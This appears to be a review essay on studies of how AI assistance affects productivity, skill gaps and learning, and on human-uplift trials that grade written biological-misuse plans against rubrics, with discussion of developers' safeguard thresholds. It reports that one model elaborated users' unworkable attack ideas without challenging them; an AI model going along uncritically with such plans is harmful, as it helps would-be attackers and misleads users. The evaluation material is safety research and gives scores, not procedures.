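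In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps? (2026)*, 1,174 adults solved a business problem for pay, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it. In the chat logs, the less educated got substantial help from the assistant, although the more educated used it somewhat more effectively. A task that depends on the concepts of a specialist field might favour educated users more than this general business problem did.

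### Entrepreneurs and open-ended problems

Access to an AI adviser did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger small-business owners in Kenya. In a five-month experiment reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4, and measured revenues and profits.

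The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average, but the effect depended on how well a business had been doing beforehand. The adviser made owners of struggling businesses do nearly 10% worse, while it may have helped owners of successful ones do over 15% better. The effect on struggling businesses was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower than on successful ones. AI advice can therefore leave weak performers worse off than no advice.

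Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice, though the weaker ones do not seem to have asked worse questions or received worse advice. A shopkeeper must judge which of several plausible suggestions suits the shop and may wait months to find out, whereas a support worker can often send a suggested reply as it stands and see from the next message how the customer took it. However, the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not the choice of advice, so successful owners may also have had more money or time to carry out good ideas.

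*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* finds that, across the wider literature, less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Experts also gained more than students in a study of biological planning. MIT has disowned a widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that reported large gains for the best materials scientists, so that paper is not evidence either way.

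### Skilled developers and newer models

If AI generally helped the least skilled most, highly skilled people would gain little from it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested such people. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects and had contributed to them for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When the developers used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

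Developers took 19% longer on the tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less. This mistaken belief may explain why they kept using tools that slowed them down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the editor's suggestions and complained that the models did not know the unwritten reasons behind their code. Earlier trials, which found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster, used artificial tasks that required no knowledge of an existing project.

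The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers rated as familiar and on those they could do from memory. One developer using an unfamiliar tool thought AI had saved three hours. These comparisons resemble skill levelling within the same people, who gained more, or lost less, on tasks they knew less about. The evidence is only moderate, because the researchers collected the ratings for only the later half of the tasks and the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. An expert programmer using an unfamiliar tool is also very different from a beginner, since the expert can still read the code and test whether it works.

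A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

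The later intervals both include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also discouraged them from joining. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some participants also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

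Asking people does not solve the problem. In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. But developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. People also take on different tasks once they have AI. They may, for example, write small programs that weren't worth the effort before, and saving a lot of time on those may add little value.

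METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these difficulties because participants could not choose a convenient task and none had to work without AI. All participants had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

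The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total uplift. It also covers a single task and does not compare stronger participants with weaker ones. Still, given the pilot and the developer trials, a fixed limit on what skilled people can gain seems unlikely. The best support workers gained nothing from an assistant built on GPT-3, but that is weak evidence about what they would gain from a model several generations later.

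### Expert practice or less room to improve

One explanation for why the least skilled gain the most is that the model passes on methods it learned from the work of many skilled people. Beginners would otherwise take months to pick up these methods. Experts gain little because they already use them. The other explanation is that strong performers have less room to improve. They may be near the top of the grading scale, or the model may be no better than they are.

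The gap between weak and strong writers can narrow even if no one receives expert practice from the model in a useful sense. Suppose that everyone hands in the model's draft, which graders give 5 out of 7. A writer who would have scored 3 gains two points, one who would have scored 5 gains nothing, and one who would have scored 6 loses a point. Noy and Zhang's results look much like this, except that strong writers kept their grades. Strong writers also saved as much time as weak ones, which fits the explanation that their grades had little room to rise, since they still had plenty of room to work faster.

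The customer-support study gives more support to the idea that expert practice spreads. The assistant had learned especially from top performers, and weaker workers' wording in chats became more like that of stronger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

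The evidence from the breakdowns is weaker than it first appears. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during breakdowns and 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and it would be odd if workers were faster without the assistant than with it. The researchers warn that breakdowns were rare and that customers may have brought different problems at those times. Workers who followed the suggestions may also have been more eager to learn in general.

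Neither explanation accounts for the Kenyan results. The struggling owners had plenty of room to improve and received much the same advice as the successful ones, yet they did worse. People must also be able to tell which advice is worth following, and on open-ended problems this ability may matter more than the quality of the advice.

Better experiments could separate the two explanations. A company could randomly give some workers an assistant trained on its best workers' chats and others an assistant trained on a random selection. If weak workers gain because the assistant passes on expert practice, they should gain more from the one trained on the best workers' chats. Researchers could also grade the model's unaided answer to every task. If people mostly adopt the model's answers, their gains should shrink as their own ability approaches the model's, and a better model should help strong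 performers again. A grading scale on which strong performers can still improve would show whether the original scale hid their gains.

A larger version of METR's pilot could test the effect of a better model if it grouped participants by earlier performance before assigning the models. To be relevant to biosecurity, the trial would also need to include people with no training in the field and record which suggestions they followed and which they rejected.

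## Performing better with AI and learning the skill

Some of the customer-support workers stayed fast when their assistant broke down, which suggests that they had learned from it. Most experiments on AI at work can't show whether this happens, because researchers measure people only while they have the model. Assisted performance is what a person achieves with the model, and retained skill is what they can still do without it. AI can greatly raise assisted performance while leaving retained skill unchanged or even lowering it.

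To separate AI's effect on assisted performance from its effect on learning, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Comparing the groups' practice scores shows the effect on assisted performance, and comparing their test scores shows the effect on learning. Students often score much higher on assignments done with AI than in supervised exams, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing. The drop in scores therefore does not show how AI affected learning, which is why a group that practises without AI is essential.

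### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, Boston Consulting Group tested its consultants again, this time on work outside their training. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports that more than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. One group received GPT-4 and a short training in using it for technical problems. The other learned to use Google and the websites where programmers look for help. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three: cleaning data with the programming language Python, answering questions about statistical analysis, and building a model to predict football results. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

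On the coding task, consultants without GPT-4 scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 also raised scores by 20 points on the statistics task and 18 on the prediction task, although the consultants stayed clearly behind the data scientists on both. The researchers had designed all three tasks so that GPT-4's unaided answers would be wrong. The same was true of the brand case in the earlier experiment, where GPT-4 made people's answers worse. A model that fails at a task on its own may therefore either help or hinder people who attempt it.

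Afterwards, everyone answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. The researchers wrote in Fortune (2024) that GPT-4 had "augmented" the consultants without "reskilling" them. The comparison shows only that a few hours with GPT-4 taught people no more than a few hours with a search engine. The researchers asked the questions only at the end, so they could not tell how much either group had learned, and five questions could easily miss a small difference. About half of the original 986 consultants also dropped out before finishing both tasks, though at similar rates in the two groups.

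Using GPT-4 for a few hours made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. When the researchers asked how likely it was to solve four problems that it could not solve, consultants who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not.

### School pupils with two kinds of tutor

The consultants who used GPT-4 learned no less than their colleagues. However, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a loss in learning among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over one term, about 50 classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils'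 grades.

The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some classes used their books and notes, others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor was also given the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Estimated average score, out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
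|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores, so its pupils seem to have learned about as much as those who used books.

GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, and its errors clearly lowered pupils' practice scores. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the errors also misled pupils in the exam, since pupils would then have done worst on problems like those GPT Base got wrong. They conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils' most common message to it was a request for the answer.

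Both tutors also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but the researchers found no significant narrowing in the exam. The weaker pupils gained ground only while they could use the model. Few pupils seem to have noticed. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

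Adults who already have related skills can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had at least a year's experience of Python but didn't know Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. All could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

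The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the available marks, though the paper reports a gap of 17%. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and those without it in about 25. A difference that small could be due to chance.

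Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
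| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The programmers without AI averaged about 65%, so most of those who asked for explanations learned roughly as much as people with no assistant. Only the two people in the last row did much better, and two is too few to support a conclusion. The participants also chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling anyway, in which case their use of the assistant only partly explains their low scores.

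Part of the explanation may be that programmers with AI ran into fewer errors, a median of one compared with three for those without it. Solving errors unaided is practice for the questions on which the AI group did worst. But participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate. Someone who expected to use Trio for years would have had more reason to understand it.

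The researchers also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording screens. Studies of learning are especially vulnerable to unauthorized AI use because participants can also cheat on the final test.

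### Trials in which students learned from AI

In other trials, people learned a good deal from AI tutoring. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a well-regarded physics course at Harvard. Over two weeks, 194 students learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, where they worked on problems together and received feedback from the teacher. The average score on the test that followed was 4.4 after the tutor and 3.6 after the class (Harvard, 2024). The tutor was much like GPT Tutor. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and told it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer.

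Other trials compared AI with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found that the two produced equivalent gains among students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 British pupils, found that the AI did at least as well as human tutors. However, expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and rewrote any they would not have sent themselves, so the trial tested AI under human supervision.

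Trials in ordinary classrooms have run for longer and produced more varied results. Google and the education organisation Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers used it in half of their lessons for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (P = 0.029). For comparison, the loss from GPT Base in the Turkish exam was about 0.2. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there usually advance by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Google also has an interest in the result.

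*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. During remedial mathematics lessons, some used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy has produced similar gains without AI, so Khanmigo probably added little. Pupils seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil can get good tutoring from it, but "most students don't use it that way".

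University trials also disagree. Chen and colleagues (2025), included in a research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, tested an AI tutor for a semester with 155 students in a US mathematics course. Students with early access did better on homework, but not significantly better on exams taken without AI. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. That trial measured learning mainly through supervised paper exams.

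### What seems to decide whether people learn

Walker and colleagues at Stanford University based their November 2026 review on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in their review that March. They conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand material than when they have it produce their work, although neither use has consistent effects.

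The Turkish trial fits their distinction but cannot prove it, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers and had the teachers' correct solutions, and either change might have prevented the loss. In another trial in the review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Students who immediately received the answer with an explanation did better on the later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. Seeing an answer may therefore do little harm if the learner also studies the reasoning behind it. Withholding answers also has a drawback, since people can stop using the tutor. Many pupils in the Tennessee study did so, according to coverage listed by EdWorkingPapers, which published the study.

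There is only weak evidence that students learn more if they have to attempt a task before getting help. Kestin's tutor encouraged a first attempt, but it also differed from the physics class in many other ways. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a related rule with 334 university students. Access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read alone first. Singh and colleagues, whose study Walker and colleagues also cover, found that withholding the AI's hints from data-science students until they had written their own made no significant difference to later test scores.

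The evidence that someone should direct pupils' use of AI is somewhat better. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives and made time for the tool in lessons, and 69% of pupils used it. In Tennessee, pupils had to decide to consult Khanmigo. The two trials also differ in country, curriculum and software, so the comparison is only suggestive. A larger trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, with 6,997 American pupils, is more informative because it randomly varied the rules of practice. Adding an AI tutor did not improve learning overall. It helped with one type of practised problem, and only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That requirement gave them a reason to understand the explanation.

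Explanations, first attempts and direction may all matter mainly because they affect how much of the work the learner still does. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui, business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less simply because they spent less time on the subject. Students who spent the saved hours studying further might not have fallen behind.

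Learners are poor judges of how much AI helps them learn. In a trial in England by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 pupils studied passages by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. They preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. Researchers know little about how long any gains last. Some American studies found that gains persisted for up to a week, but the review found no good evidence over longer periods.

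AI tutoring also does not reliably help weak learners most. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already better at mathematics gained more from it. If AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers on a task, that is therefore a poor guide to who will learn from it.

### When the person needs the skill

Learning hardly matters for tasks in which a person can consult a model at every step and act on its advice by typing or copying. The consultants could clean data with GPT-4, and their code worked equally well whether or not they could have written it alone. The same applies to misuse, since a person with harmful aims doesn't need to learn what a model will keep supplying.

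People who use the model still need judgement to notice when its output is wrong. The programmers who used AI were weakest at finding errors, and the consultants were overconfident in GPT-4. A user can make up for poor judgement by trying again if a program or instrument can check the result. But if mistakes stay hidden until much later, or each attempt is expensive, the user needs some of the knowledge that the model was supposed to replace.

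Other tasks require manual skill. A model can describe how to tie a surgical knot, but the person must still control the thread, and much laboratory work likewise depends on tacit knowledge. AI can help people learn such skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four small studies of simulated surgery, with 268 participants in total. Experts rated the technical skill of trainees taught by AI 0.20 points higher than that of trainees taught by human experts, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.39. The reviewers consider this evidence low certainty. The trainees also practised the movements on simulators, so the result provides little evidence about someone who has only written advice and must get a procedure right on the first attempt.

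## Studies of written plans for biological misuse

Because researchers can't ask people to carry out a biological attack, these studies ask them to write a plan for one and then ask specialists whether it would work. Each participant or team receives the same brief and a time limit, and the specialists score the plans against a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain. Researchers keep the plans secret, and usually the rubrics too, so outsiders see little more than the scores.

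Some of these scores measure how much of a plan is right, while others count critical failures, meaning errors that would each defeat the plan by themselves. A plan can be mostly right and still contain a critical failure, just as an engineer can get 19 of 20 calculations right and still design a bridge that falls down.

### A classroom exercise and RAND's red-team study

The question first drew wide attention through an exercise at MIT. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) describes three groups of three or four people without scientific training, who spent an hour asking chatbots for help with planning a pandemic. The organisers, who called it "a qualitative classroom exercise", found the answers worrying enough to publish a warning. But they had no comparison group without chatbots and did not grade any plans, and the participants could also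 use search engines. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with beginners, but not whether the beginners got further than they would have with a search engine alone.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison between teams with and without a language model. The RAND study used teams of three researchers who played attackers. They were not novices, since the suggested mix was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The main experiment had twelve teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

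Four specialists in biology and four in security rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest ratings, and rated the plans again. The researchers combined the biological rating B and the operational rating O into a viability score, the geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The geometric mean of these scores is 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. Using the geometric mean lowers the score of a plan that is strong on only one side, which makes sense because an attack would need both.

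The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model 3.30 (P = 0.64). No plan reached the scale's "satisfactory" band. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack. However, the 12 published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the experiment could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

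A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, so they were the study's closest equivalent to novices. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest results. The third team was highly skilled with language models and scored 5.24, the best result. However, only four specialists graded its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attribute this team's success in biology mainly to diligent reading of published research, not to the model. The study had no internet-only teams with similar backgrounds, so it can't show how much the model helped either kind of team.

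Refusals also limit what the study can show. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. RAND therefore measured how much the public models of 2023 helped people with the models' safeguards in place. This is useful, but a developer deciding how strong its safeguards must be needs to know what the model could do without them, which a trial with so many refusals can't measure.

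### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) studied 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 received a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 received the standard version, with its refusals.

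Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different case so that the answers would not form a single usable plan. Its specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
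|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (key steps present) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (necessary detail present) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time either. With about 25 people in each half of a group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

The verdict also depended on a statistical choice that drew public criticism. Because OpenAI tested many combinations of measure, task and group, it guarded against false positives with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold would be 0.005. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Critics focused on this point, as Walsh (2024) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.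 Their complaint has some merit, since total accuracy was an obvious choice for a primary outcome. But OpenAI's tests were also one-sided, designed to detect only improvement, which made significance easier to reach. On balance, GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little.

The greater gain among experts could come from their knowledge, from their version of GPT-4, which refused less often than the students' version, or from both. The students spent a good deal of time dealing with refusals. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of their conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

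The gain in completeness may simply reflect how much participants wrote down. Language models write at length, whereas someone using a search engine may find a detail and not bother to record it. OpenAI raises this possibility, which applies to any study that awards points for detail.

### Anthropic's trials with novices

OpenAI and RAND had tested models of roughly the GPT-4 generation. By 2025 the models were much better, and Anthropic was publishing trials in its system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. Anthropic hired the participants, whom it calls novices, through two outside contractors. The internet-only group had basic online resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.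 The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio to internet only) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

An earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. All participants in the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trial made critical errors, whether or not they had a model.

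Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents this result as an update to RAND's because models had improved greatly since 2023. But the two studies also differ in their participants, time limits, grading and, most importantly, refusals. The comparison between Claude models is better evidence that newer models help more, because it keeps most of those things fixed. However, the version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic tested was an early one, probably weaker than the one it released.

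The groups were too small to measure the uplift precisely. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and other readings of the figures make it wider. Opus 4 probably did help, but the second decimal place of the estimate means little.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has also tested people with PhD-level training in biology, which bears on whether experts pose the greater risk. The participants, who had no background in biological weapons, wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for three models. The internet-only scores below are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

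| Model | Score with model | Internet-only score | Uplift | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Participants scored a third higher with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4, but uplift rose by only 8%, probably because everyone in the later trial had four days instead of two, which also raised the internet-only group's scores. Anthropic divides each result by that of its own comparison group to account for such differences. The ratio still depends on how much time people have, so it may not be the same for a determined attacker with no deadline.

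The next trial, in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gave biologists 16 hours over three days to write a protocol. Six used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also worked alone, with extra software tools, in five runs. Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four.

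The older Opus 4.5 seems to have done better than its successor, with 5.6 critical failures in this card (5.8 in the earlier one). But Opus 4.5's users had an extra day, and with about ten people in a group, a difference of one failure can easily arise by chance. Comparisons between neighbouring models are therefore unreliable, though the fall from 8.4 to 4.3 over several generations is harder to dismiss.

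Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures when working alone, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. On this task, the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself. If that holds more widely, written trials will increasingly measure the model's abilities rather than its users'.

In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic event. Outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. There was no comparison group without the model, so the graders had to estimate its contribution. The graders also noticed that the model elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic reports that specialists could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, so the graders' standard was demanding but achievable.

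### From a score to a decision about safeguards

Developers run these trials to decide how closely to guard a model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of mass harm. ASL-4 applied to models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. The ASL-3 protections include automated filters that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

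Anthropic had set two uplift thresholds for the novice trial. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to the lower threshold to rule out danger and released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Concerns had also come from specialists who questioned the model and from automated tests of virology tasks. The decision was sound because the ratio was too imprecise to show that the true uplift was below 2.8.

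The trial could fail to clear a model, but it could not have reached the upper line, the ratio that Anthropic associated with serious risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a difference between scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

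Anthropic attributes both lines to its own threat analysis. A ratio suits such an analysis. If expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage each success does, then a model that triples the chance of success also triples the expected harm, provided nothing else changes. But a rubric score does not measure the chance of success. If every plan contains a fatal error, a rise in score from 25% to 63% leaves that chance at zero for the plans as written. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how measured uplift translates to the real world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimate. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2024. It counted answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 as more concerning, but said that nobody yet knew what level of access to information would be dangerous.

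Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it registered that an uplift above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. The uplift was 1.97, so an average score about 0.01 higher would have crossed the threshold. The company judged that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 protections, citing this trial and several other tests, and noted that its thresholds were very cautious because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. For Mythos Preview, it set the threshold at 1.8 critical failures. The model's average was 4.3, which is well above 1.8 but would have counted as an important signal under the earlier threshold of 4.5.

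Anthropic had meanwhile changed the threshold the trial counted towards, from ASL-4 for Opus 4.5 to a lower one, CB-1, for Mythos Preview. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and its safeguards were already in place. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic had reasons for each change, but a result that would once have been a warning about the higher level was now unremarkable because it counted towards the lower one.

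For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on specialists' judgement. Over a dozen specialists explored scenarios with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic would have seen a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least three specialists, making up at least a third of the group, had given a 4. Several specialists felt the model helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

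In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again places its strongest model below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has revised its threshold to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and says its models do not meet it. Anthropic had signalled a revision in the Mythos Preview card, arguing that under a literal reading of the old wording many models already gave "significant help", if only by making people more productive. The argument is reasonable, but the revision made the threshold more demanding as the models approached it.

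### What a written plan can and cannot show

Graders judge a written plan that nobody carries out. Anthropic, which shares some of the specialists' doubts recorded in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, calls written trials imperfect proxies for real-world scenarios, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It notes that even with a perfect protocol, a considerable gap would remain between writing and doing. On this view, written trials overstate the danger, and hands-on trials with novices are the better test.

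Written trials can also understate uplift. Participants hand in a plan and stop, whereas someone carrying it out might discover an error, return to the model and try again. A count of critical failures does not distinguish errors that would show up early from those that would stay hidden. Walsh argues that two plans in the early studies could earn the same low score for different reasons, and that comparing those reasons might teach more than comparing averages. In OpenAI's study, someone who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the task, so a nearly complete answer could score as low as a very poor one.

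Fluent writing may also sway graders, as the consulting experiment suggests. A detailed rubric gives some protection. Counting specific errors also helps, since fluent prose does not remove a mistake that a specialist is looking for. The fall in critical failures is therefore more convincing than the rise in scores.

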